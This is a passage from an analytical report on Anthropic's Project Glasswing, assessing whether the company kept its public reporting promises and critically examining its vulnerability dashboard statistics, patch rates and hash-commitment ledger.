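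On a fair reading, Anthropic probably met the words of its promise in May and delivered a large part of the substance in October. The May update also created an expectation that Anthropic met late and only in part, because the October figures were totals rather than the promised detail. Anthropic never said publicly whether it considered the promise kept. A sentence on 6 July stating either that the May update was the report or that the report would be late would have been easy to write, and would have given outsiders a definite claim to argue about.

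According to Anthropic, the October merger was to move existing Glasswing members into the most permissive tier of the enlarged Cyber Verification Program. This makes Glasswing's results harder to follow, because readers will now have to separate them from those of a larger programme, about which the April announcement made no promises.

### The promised recommendations

In the sentence right after the 90-day commitment, Anthropic also promised to work with "leading security organizations" to produce practical recommendations on how security practice should change. This second promise attracted much less attention. It listed seven possible topics, including vulnerability disclosure, software updates, standards for regulated industries and automated patching. Anthropic set no date, named none of the organisations, and said only that the recommendations would "potentially" include these topics.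 It can therefore hardly be late, and it could leave out any of the topics without breaking the promise.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic published what it called an initial set of recommendations. It advised companies to expect about ten times as many vulnerability reports, to rehearse for five security incidents in the same week, and to send a software maintainer a report only when a person has verified the finding and is willing to sign the report. The recommendations are specific and touch on most of the seven topics. But Anthropic based them on what its own security teams and researchers had seen, and three days was too short for much collaboration with anyone else. The company said it would update the guidance as its work with Glasswing partners continued.

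Later documents contain some of the same material. The May update has a page of advice to developers and network defenders, which Anthropic acknowledged was not new. In the June expansion post, the company said it was working on ways to share good practice in reporting flaws to open-source maintainers. No joint recommendations with named security organisations had turned up by 19 November. The April advice is useful, but it does not fulfil the part of the promise about working with others. Agreement among several organisations would have carried more weight than advice from the company selling the model.

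### Earlier promises to report

AI developers have made public promises of this kind since 2023, and outsiders have checked several of them.

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. One of the commitments was to report publicly on the abilities and limits of new models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a scoring sheet and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The worst results were on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

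Those scores measure only what companies disclosed, not everything they did. A company that guarded its weights well but wrote nothing about it would have scored zero. Disclosure is still the right thing to measure when judging promises to report, and the study concluded that companies making public commitments should also publish evidence that they are keeping them.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, resemble the Glasswing promise more closely because they included a deadline. Sixteen companies, later 20, agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In March 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with published policies, or 60% of the eventual signatories. The companies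 had also agreed to be open about how they applied their frameworks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. This exception is wider than "that can be disclosed" in explicitly covering commercial secrets, but it also states a test that readers can argue about.

Counting published frameworks can give a company too much credit for a provisional one. Elon Musk's company xAI released a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May and published the finished framework in August. The promise was short, public and dated, so outsiders noticed the delay within days.

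In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gave AI developers a standard questionnaire on how they follow the code of conduct that the G7 agreed in its Hiroshima process. Twenty organisations, from the largest American developers to very small firms, had answered by the first round that April, and the OECD compared their replies in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). Fixed questions make it easier to notice when one company avoids something that the others answered. Companies still write their own answers, which the OECD does not audit.

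The accord on deceptive AI content in the 2024 elections was the weakest of these arrangements. Twenty technology companies signed it in Munich in February 2024, and the number later rose to 27. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, compared the companies' public statements with the accord's commitments. Many signatories could describe steps they had taken, such as labelling AI-generated images. But the accord set no measures of success and did not require companies to report in a common form, so the Brennan Center could not establish how well those steps had worked. The Glasswing promise has a deadline, unlike the accord's general commitment to be transparent, but it also sets no measures of success.

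The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose, whether or not they promised to. It scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions about how it builds its models and what happens after release. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, compared with 58 for the previous year's group. Part of the fall comes from harder questions and a different set of companies, so it does not show that every developer became more secretive.

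A developer can earn a point on the index with quite general information. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned the point for explaining how it acquires training data by citing a passage that lists broad categories, such as public web pages, non-public data from third parties and data from users who had opted in. The passage answers the question but doesn't include how much data came from each source. A programme report that mentioned every expected topic without giving figures for any of them would leave readers with the same gap.

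### A promise that Anthropic rewrote

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. Its best-known element was a pledge to pause rather than train or release more dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Glasswing, and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

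Anthropic argued that a pause by one company achieves little, because if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors continued. In place of the pledge, the new version commits Anthropic to publishing safety goals and regular "risk reports" on the dangers of its models and how it is handling them.

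Critics found this unconvincing, for a reason that applies to voluntary promises in general. A pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and it would hurt most when rivals are close behind. A version that lapses in that situation commits the company to very little. Chris Painter of METR, whom Time also interviewed, worried that without fixed points at which development has to stop, danger could grow gradually and never trigger an alarm. Anthropic can reasonably reply that it never claimed the power to hold back an industry alone, but that was just as true in 2023, when the company made the pledge and took credit for it.

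The new version put more weight on publication, and Anthropic's publication record has already drawn complaints. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how Mythos changed its risk analysis, and that the company "probably messed up" the requirement that applies when it deploys a model publicly. The author was less sure that Anthropic broke a related 30-day rule for models in internal use, because the company could defend itself with a slightly favourable reading of the text. The author considers these small details that matter mainly because they suggest the company has trouble following its own checklist.

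Anthropic has also changed the standards it measures itself against. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new definition may well be better, but someone who read only that the models had not crossed the threshold would not learn that they might have crossed the old one. The article adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, can now demand an outside audit of these reports but has not asked for one.

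Anthropic made the February change openly, under a new version number, and critics could compare the two texts line by line. With the Glasswing promise, however, it left the original sentence unchanged on its website and, in the May update, postponed the fuller account to an unspecified date.

### What to expect from the next promise

Earlier studies found that 12 of 20 companies published a safety framework around the Seoul deadline, and that companies earned a little over half the available marks on the White House commitments. As a rough starting point, a reader who knew nothing else about a developer might therefore give it somewhat better than even odds of producing a promised document on time. But the same large companies appear in nearly all these studies, so the five together provide much less evidence than five independent studies would.

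The type of promise matters more than the average rate at which companies keep their promises. Companies tend to deliver when they promise a single document that they can write themselves and whose absence would be obvious. They do worse when they have to collect information from others or publish figures that may look bad. The Glasswing commitment included both types. Anthropic shared its general lessons early, but the number of fixes in partners' software came late and from a minority of partners.

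Anthropic missed its own 90-day deadlines for disclosing individual flaws in the same year that it set a 90-day deadline for the whole programme. In November, Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reported that the company had still not published high- and critical-severity findings that had passed the limit in its policy. It was giving the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days before publishing. Such a delay can protect users whose software has no fix yet, and Anthropic disclosed the backlog itself.

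Whichever developer runs the next restricted programme, readers can be fairly confident that it will publish something about what it learned. They should put the chance of a full count of fixes by the promised day well below one half, unless the developer has said in advance which figures it will collect and from whom.

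## Reading the figures on vulnerabilities found and fixed

Anthropic's public dashboard has its most detailed figures on fixes. The same work can look like a success or a failure depending on which figure a reader picks. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, a true-positive rate of 94.2% and 629 patches. These numbers are compatible because they describe different groups of findings.

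The dashboard covers only part of Glasswing. It tracks Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software and leaves out what partners found in their private code. It also includes findings by Claude models other than Mythos Preview, so readers cannot credit all the results to the restricted model.

### From candidates to patches

The May column shows the figures that Anthropic published when it opened the dashboard.

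| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | Findings that an outside security firm checked |
| Confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 | Real bugs, including duplicates and bugs the maintainer won't fix |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | Confirmed findings sent to maintainers |
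| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | Findings sent without that review, possibly including false positives |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | The two kinds of report together |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer has answered |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 | Reports for which the maintainer has since released a fix |

Findings can skip stages, so the group at one stage is not always contained in the group before it. Nearly two thirds of the reports went directly to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers can also patch a flaw without answering the report, so some of the 629 patched findings may not be among the 3,635 acknowledged ones.

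Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, Anthropic had reported 1,862, or 31%. It says many confirmed bugs are unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Others among the remaining 4,147 are presumably duplicates that need no report, but Anthropic does not say how many. The split between unreported bugs and duplicates matters to software users because a maintainer cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported.

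Even "patched" is slightly ambiguous. Anthropic says on the dashboard that it counts fixes that maintainers have released, but in its glossary it says that a patch has "landed", which in open-source projects often means only that someone has added the change to the shared code. Users may wait weeks for a release that contains it. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, checked three flaws that Anthropic had publicised in February and found that two of the fixes were not in any release.

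Anthropic also counts 733 CVE and GHSA identifiers for its findings, more than the number of patches, but it lists only those already public. Identifiers do not match findings one to one. For example, one FreeBSD flaw has two CVE numbers, and a single advisory for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP covers three findings.

### Choosing the denominator

Dividing 629 patches by 5,087 reports gives 12.4%, the ratio to use for maintainers' progress on the reports they received. Dividing the patches by 37,966 candidates gives 1.7%, which measures progress through the whole process, from a model first flagging a possible vulnerability to the release of a fix.

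The 1.7% is a poor measure of maintainers' work because Anthropic had not reported about 87% of the candidates to them. It is also a poor measure of the model's accuracy because nobody had checked most of those candidates. But quoting only the 12.4% leaves out Anthropic's very large backlog. Dividing patches by confirmed findings gives 10.5%, but this figure has no clear meaning because some patches fixed bugs the outside firms had never reviewed.

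These distinctions partly explain why the May data looked "fishy" to Schneier, who noted that almost none of the flaws had a patch. By then, maintainers had heard about only 7% of the candidates.

The share of reports with a known patch can also rise while the number without one grows. Between May and November the share doubled, from 6.1% to 12.4%, and the number without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The share helps show whether maintainers are making progress, while the number without a known patch shows how many known flaws remain open.

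### What the true-positive rate includes

The outside firms reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 of them to be real bugs, which is the true-positive rate of 94.2%. The 6,009 include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is not normally reachable. The share of findings that were new flaws worth fixing is therefore lower than 94%.

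Anthropic counts this way because the firms give their verdicts before the maintainer has seen the report, and only the maintainer can decide whether to fix the bug. Anthropic adds that a firm can get a verdict wrong, and describes the number of true positives as only one proxy for impact. It considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to show progress.

The definition is useful for judging whether a model invents bugs, since a model that rediscovers a known bug has still found a real one, but it is a poor measure of how much a programme added to what maintainers already knew. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a model's findings to open-source maintainers who sign up. Professional testers checked 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source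 maintainers* (2026), 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The true-positive rate is 99% by the dashboard's definition, but only 88% of the findings met the criteria for disclosure.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that, as models improve, separate finders increasingly discover the same bugs. A programme could therefore keep a very high true-positive rate while reporting fewer and fewer flaws that nobody else had found.

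#### Applying the rate to unreviewed findings

The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Multiplying all 37,966 by 94.2% would give about 35,800 real bugs, but this is valid only if the reviewed findings are representative of the rest. They probably are not, because Anthropic prioritises high- and critical-severity findings. Reviewers may also prefer findings that are easy to reproduce, and those are more likely to be real.

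Without that assumption, the share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed candidate is false, to 99%, if every one is real. If half of the unreviewed candidates are real, the share is 57%.

Readers have some reason to be cautious about unreviewed findings. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports from OSS Scanner, confirmed six and had yet to decide on nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). One project is too small a sample to establish how reliable unreviewed findings are in general, and new bugs may be harder to find in curl than in most projects.

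Anthropic could get a much better estimate by having the firms review 400 of the remaining candidates, chosen at random. The result would normally fall within about five percentage points of the true rate. This would take fairly little work, because the firms have reviewed more than ten times that many candidates since May.

### The projection of 3,900 serious flaws

Anthropic extrapolated in this way in its May update. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094, or 62.4%, were both real and serious. Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by 62.4% and wrote that the model was on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

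Anthropic was right to use the 62.4%. If it had used the 90.6% of findings that were real at any severity, the projection would have been about 5,600. But reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 of the 3,900, and the other 2,800 or so were an estimate about findings that they had not yet examined. Anthropic did not say how it had chosen which findings to review first. The total changes a great deal with the assumption about the rest:

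| Share of the 4,450 unreviewed findings that are real and serious | Projected total of serious flaws |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 2,000 |
| 40% | about 2,900 |
| 62.4% (Anthropic's assumption) | about 3,900 |
| 80% | about 4,700 |

Even the lowest of these totals would be a remarkable number of flaws to find in a few months. The evidence that Mythos Preview finds many serious flaws does not depend on the projection, which would have been more informative as a range than as a single figure.

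#### Who rated the severity

The November dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with the outside firms' for 1,868 findings. Claude rated 1,430 of these as high or critical, and the firms rated 96% of those at one of the same two levels. In May, the firms had agreed on only 69% of the real findings that Mythos Preview had rated as serious.

The way Anthropic selects findings probably explains much of the change, though Claude may also have become better at judging severity. The November comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic tries to report serious ones first. When a firm downgrades a finding to low severity, Anthropic has less reason to report it, so the comparison may leave out many disagreements.

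Claude's ratings and the firms' differ most at the critical level. Claude rated 302 of the 1,868 findings as critical, while the firms rated only 189 that way. Anthropic says the firms tend to give lower ratings because they consider each project's own severity rules. A headline count of critical flaws should therefore come from the firms or the maintainers where possible. In May, about a third of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported were unreviewed findings with only Claude's rating.

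### Comparing reports of the same age

A patch rate for all reports depends heavily on how recent they are. For example, if maintainers always fix 10% of reports within a month and 60% within six months, a developer with 1,000 six-month-old reports and 1,000 month-old ones will have a patch rate of 35%. If it had 4,000 month-old reports instead, the rate would be 20%, although maintainers had worked just as quickly. A developer could improve its rate by pausing its reports.

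This effect probably makes the 12.4% look worse than it should. The ledger figures Garrity published in September imply that Anthropic had reported at most about 2,300 findings by its 26 August update. So more than half of the 5,087 reports were probably less than 70 days old on 2 November, and their maintainers still had time left in the usual 90-day window.

Anthropic does not publish a patch rate by age of report, but readers can work out a limit for the older ones. It had reported 1,596 findings by 22 May, so all of them were at least 164 days old on 2 November. Anthropic knew of 629 patches by then, across all its reports. Even if every one of those patches fixed a finding from the May group, the patch rate for that group would be:

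629 ÷ 1,596 = 39%

The patch rate for the May group is at least 6%, since maintainers had already patched 97 of its findings by 22 May. It is at most 39%, so at least 61% of the group had no known patch after more than five months. The true rate is very likely below 39%, because a rate that high would mean maintainers had fixed none of the roughly 3,500 findings that Anthropic reported later.

The calculation could still understate the share of flaws patched. Anthropic has since found duplicates among its reports, and removing any from the 1,596 May reports would raise the limit, which would reach 50% if 338 were duplicates. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may not know of every patch. In addition, 1,129 of the May reports went out without outside review, and any false positives among them count in the denominator even though they need no patch.

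Patch rates depend on the severity of findings as well as their age. As of May, maintainers had patched 14% of the high- and critical-severity findings they knew about, and 2% of the others (22 of 1,066). Maintainers sensibly prioritise serious bugs, so a developer that passes on many minor ones will have a lower overall patch rate than one that holds them back. Readers can filter the dashboard by severity and date of discovery. They would also need the date each finding was reported to its maintainer, since it may wait a long time for review first.

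### Why three totals fell in November

In the update of 2 November, the cumulative totals for all reports, direct reports and acknowledged reports were lower than a month earlier, although a cumulative count should normally only rise. Anthropic explains that many findings it had reported were duplicates of its own other findings, and that it stopped counting these, along with some it had withdrawn.

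Anthropic did not give the size of the fall in its explanation, but other figures allow a rough estimate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. The November dashboard shows 3,225, about a third fewer. VulnCheck found a matching change in the ledger, where entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November.

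The correction was right, because two reports of the same bug need only one patch, and Anthropic announced it. But it also raised the reported patch rate. With another 1,700 reports in the denominator, the November rate would have been about 9.3% rather than 12.4%. The apparent improvement from October to November therefore came partly from recounting, and Anthropic gave no corrected totals for earlier months.

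The maintainers had still received the duplicates and had to read them. Anthropic did not reduce the number of candidates, 37,966, when it made the correction. It defines candidates as distinct findings, but if about a third of its direct reports repeated others, many of the candidates may be repeats too.

### Anthropic's reasons for the low number of patches

Readers can now test the three reasons in Anthropic's May update (recent reports, unannounced fixes and overloaded maintainers) against five more months of figures.

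The argument about timing was fair in May and still explains part of the low overall rate in November, but not why at least 61% of the May reports had no known patch after 164 days.

In the same update, Anthropic said that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. That is hard to reconcile with only 75 patches for 530 such bugs, unless the average covers only bugs that maintainers had already fixed, as such averages usually do. If maintainers fix three bugs out of ten after 7, 14 and 21 days and leave the other seven open for two months, the average time to fix is 14 days, even though most of the bugs have been open for two months.

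Maintainers don't announce every fix. Of the 75 serious bugs that Anthropic knew maintainers had fixed by May, ten had no public advisory. Anthropic uses Claude to search for unannounced fixes and says it probably misses some. But it would have to miss a great many to raise the fix rate much. If 80% of the bugs in the May reports had been fixed, Anthropic would have missed about 650 fixes in that group alone, more than all the fixes it knows about.

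The evidence is strongest for maintainer overload. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites curl's lead developer as saying that security reports had doubled in a year. Anthropic's reports per affected project also rose, from an average of 5.7 in May to 7.5 in November. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, though part of that fall may be because many of the reports were recent. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) accepts that many projects are already overwhelmed by reports.

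Companies that fix their own code seem to patch vulnerabilities much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, had used a public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed the difference to open source's reliance on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This supports the view that the shortage is of people to make repairs, but Anthropic did not say how many vulnerabilities those customers had found, so readers cannot compare patch rates.

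Overload does not fully excuse the result, because Anthropic decides how many reports to send. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to seek agreement on a sustainable pace before sending many reports to one project, and to include a candidate patch when its tools produce one. It also offers to help maintainers finish the patch. In August it put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to pay for patching, TNW (2026) reported. These steps could help maintainers fix more vulnerabilities.

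OSS Scanner mainly addresses a different shortage, that of people to validate findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes this shortage as the bottleneck, and the service gets around it by sending unreviewed findings to maintainers. Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified serious reports. It may well be useful to them, but it moves the work of checking from Anthropic's contractors to the maintainers.

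Maintainers may also leave some bugs unfixed because they think them unimportant. Malcolm raised this possibility in February about the flaws that had no CVE number. Anthropic's definition of a true positive allows for this by including bugs that maintainers will not fix. If Anthropic published the reason whenever a maintainer closed a report without a patch, readers could tell how much of the shortfall comes from overload and how much from disagreement about which bugs matter.

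### The partners' ten thousand flaws

Partners found far more vulnerabilities than Anthropic's open-source work did, but the public knows much less about their findings. The May update did not break down the ten thousand serious flaws by partner, product or stage of repair. It is also a little unclear who found them, because Anthropic first attributes them to itself and its roughly 50 partners, and later to the partners alone. The second attribution fits better with its statement that most partners had each found hundreds.

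TNW's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* combined two separate counts when it said that Glasswing had found more than 10,000 critical flaws across 1,000 open-source projects and that only 97 had been patched. The 10,000 were flaws of high or critical severity, found mainly or entirely by partners in their own software. The 97 were patches for flaws of any severity that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers. Dividing 97 by 10,000 therefore doesn't give the share of flaws patched in either group.

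Individual companies' results are more useful. Mozilla's figure of 271 vulnerabilities covers repairs as well as discoveries and refers to a version anyone can look up, Firefox 150. It does not include the vulnerabilities' severity. Anthropic lists Mozilla with the model's outside testers, so the 271 may not be part of the ten thousand.

Anthropic's earlier work on Firefox shows why it matters whether a company counts reports or vulnerabilities. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 source files and sent Mozilla 112 unique reports, most of which led to fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla had encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, even crashes that might have no security implications. According to the May update, the 271 vulnerabilities were more than ten times the number Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148, which implies that the earlier number was below 28. Counting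 the 112 reports instead would have made Opus 4.6 look at least four times as productive.

Of Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs, 400 were of high or critical severity. This breakdown is more informative than a single total because it shows that four fifths of the bugs were less serious. Cloudflare also judged the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic gave neither the rate nor the number of bugs Cloudflare had fixed.

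Anthropic said most partners had found hundreds of flaws, while SecurityWeek reported that Mythos had helped Palo Alto Networks find dozens. With results varying this widely, a few partners could account for much of the ten thousand. A table of how many flaws each partner found and fixed, with names removed if necessary, would show whether they did without describing any of the flaws.

Anthropic later published a similar total for its own systems. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. The total usefully counts repairs, but readers do not know how many of the issues were serious or how many others remain open.

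### The figures a report should give

A report on a restricted-access programme should let readers judge how quickly flaws get fixed, how much the fixes protect users, and whether the restricted model was needed. The measures below would provide most of this information.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What Anthropic had published by November |
|---|---|---|
| Patch rate by age and severity | Share of reports fixed within 30, 45, 90 and 180 days, using a firm's or maintainer's severity rating | Overall totals, with filters for severity and discovery date |
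| Median time to fix | Time by which maintainers had fixed half of all reports, counting those still open | An average for serious bugs, in May |
| Duplicates | Share of confirmed findings that were already known or repeated another finding | Duplicates marked in the ledger, but still part of the true-positive rate |
| Installation | Share of affected systems running the fixed version after a set time | A warning that patches may not be widely installed |
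| Exploitation | Number of flaws that attackers used, before and after the patch | No total |
| Cost per confirmed flaw | Model use, review and maintainers' time, divided by the number of new confirmed flaws | No total |
| Comparison with other tools | New flaws that other models or methods missed in the same code | Examples such as Firefox |

Disclosure deadlines are convenient flaw ages for measuring patch rates. Anthropic's deadlines for flaws it reports from 2027 are 30 and 45 days. Google's Project Zero, which searches for unknown flaws, currently publishes after 90 days and will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). If developers measured patch rates at the same ages, readers could compare programmes of different sizes and starting dates.

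The median time to fix has to include open reports, or it will have the same fault as the two-week average. If maintainers have fixed fewer than half the reports, there is no median yet, and the developer should say so. The May group probably still had no median in November, unless it included many duplicates, false positives and unannounced fixes.

Installation of fixes is hard to measure for a library like wolfSSL but much easier for browsers and cloud services, whose makers can often see which versions are running. A developer could ask those partners for figures and leave the entries for other products blank. Partial data would still be useful if the report listed the products covered.

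A low number of exploited flaws can be a good or bad sign. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 CVEs it attributed to Anthropic. Maintainers may have fixed the others before attackers could use them, or attackers may not have found them worth using. A report would have to include the severity of each exploited flaw, and whether the attack came before or after the patch, to distinguish between these explanations.

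Anthropic has published cost estimates for attacks. The Atlantic Council cites one from Anthropic's security team of roughly $2,000 to turn a recently disclosed flaw into a working exploit. An equivalent figure for defence would need to cover the outside firms' fees and an allowance for maintainers' time, because checking the results of a cheap scan can be expensive. It should also leave out duplicates, which cost money to check but add nothing new.

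The decision to restrict the model depends most on how it compares with other tools. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. The Firefox results suggest that Mythos Preview has a large advantage over Opus 4.6, but the two models examined different versions of the browser, and the people running the later test had learned from the earlier one. A better test would give both models the same code, budget and reviewers, and count the serious flaws that only the restricted model found. Developers should repeat this test regularly, because public models are catching up. Anthropic says language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of how well they find vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

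## Checking a report against outside records

Almost every figure on Anthropic's dashboard comes from Anthropic's own records. Outsiders can check some of these figures against records that other people keep, such as maintainers' release notes, the CVE catalogue and saved copies of web pages. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of hash commitments, which lets readers check that it has not rewritten a finding since publishing its hash.

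### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string called a digest. The same document always gives the same digest, and changing one comma gives a completely different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its digest, or to write two documents with the same digest. A developer can therefore publish the digest of a secret document now and the document later, and anyone can confirm that the document matches the digest.

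In a small example from November 2026, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi obtained an unpublished Anthropic paper and posted a hash of its title. A security researcher, Michael Debono, then posted a title with a matching hash. The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) repeated the calculation and got the same answer. The match was good evidence that Debono had the right title, but not that the paper's result was correct. Hashing is also a weak way to hide a short text, since anyone who guesses the text can confirm the guess.

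The documents behind Anthropic's ledger are too long and detailed to guess. Anthropic describes how it makes each hash:

1. It writes the details of the finding into a document. These include the project, the type of bug, the version and location of the code, the time of discovery, the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm, a description, and steps to reproduce the bug. The document contains only a hash of the proof of concept, the file that demonstrates the flaw. Anything unknown or left out at this point appears as "null".
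2. It puts the document into a standard form of JSON, a common format for structured data, with the fields sorted and no spaces between them. Otherwise the same facts with different spacing would give a different digest.
3. It runs the document through SHA-3-512, a public standard, which produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters.

The document does not include the date Anthropic told the maintainer or the date of the patch, so the hash does not protect either one. These are the two dates readers most need to judge how fast people acted.

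| Stage | What readers can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure period ends | Also the identifier, project and type of bug, and a page with the original document |
| Withdrawn or marked duplicate before that point | The hash and commitment date, with the new status |

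To verify an entry, a reader downloads the original document, computes its SHA-3-512 digest and compares the result with the hash in the ledger.

### What a match proves

A matching hash proves that the report's text has not changed since Anthropic published the hash, but not that the bug is real, serious or new, because a mistaken report can be hashed too.

A match also doesn't prove that the ledger is complete. Anthropic lists only findings that it has reported or plans to report. In November the ledger had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates, so about 81% of the candidates had no hash. Anthropic could drop any of those without leaving a public trace.

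Someone can also misuse hash commitments by publishing the hashes of ten different predictions and later revealing only the one that came true. To guard against this, Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, so readers can at least count the entries it has not opened. In November, 2,073 entries (28% of the ledger) were withdrawn or duplicates, and readers may never see the text of most of them. There can be innocent reasons for this. For example, when Anthropic edits the details of a finding, it creates a new entry and withdraws the old one. But outsiders cannot check whether this explains a particular withdrawal if the entry stays sealed.

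#### Dating an entry

The commitment date is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic warns that it comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date on which Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. Anthropic used to make stronger claims. Its *Disclosure ledger* originally described each hash as "published immediately as proof of possession", and in May Anthropic wrote that the ledger allowed it to prove a finding's commitment date. Neither claim could have stayed true through the summer, because Anthropic did not update the ledger between 22 May and late August, so a hash with a June date could have first appeared in public more than two months later.

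Readers can check Anthropic's dates against an independent copy of the ledger. If a web archive saved the ledger on 1 September and that copy contains a hash, Anthropic had settled the hashed text by then, whatever date it gives. The copy has to include the hashes. Coopersmith's mailing-list post of 23 May recorded that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries but did not reproduce them, so it is evidence of how long the list was on that date, but not of which findings were on it.

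Anthropic also publishes a checksum with each update, a single hash of all the data behind the page. Anyone can save it and use it later to check whether that day's data has changed. A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, describes a log that requires timestamps as well as hashes. The draft has no official standing, but Anthropic could easily add timestamps from an outside service.

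### Why the rival counts differ

VulnCheck's totals differ widely from Anthropic's. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 fixed vulnerabilities in the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches. VulnCheck also attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic, but Anthropic counted 230.

| Number | Who counted | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 629 | Anthropic | Reported findings for which it knows of a later fix |
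| 217 | VulnCheck, from the ledger | Ledger entries with the status "fixed" |
| 230 | Anthropic | CVE numbers issued for findings in the ledger, some not yet public |
| 442 | VulnCheck | CVE numbers it can attribute to Anthropic from any public source |

#### Patches and "fixed" entries

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checked VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard, treats the 217 as part of the 629. This seems right. A gap is most likely due to delay, because Anthropic normally waits some weeks after a patch before revealing a finding. If an entry becomes "fixed" only when Anthropic reveals it, the ledger will always lag behind the dashboard.

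The history of the two counts shows how much delay can explain.

| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Difference | 70 | 219 | 412 |

By 2 November, at least 68 days had passed since each of the 421 patches that Anthropic knew about in August. That is longer than the 45-day wait in Anthropic's earlier policy and the 30-day wait in its current one, so the ledger should have had at least 421 fixed entries, but it had 217. The normal wait can account for at most 208 of the 412 missing entries, which leaves at least 204 that need a different explanation.

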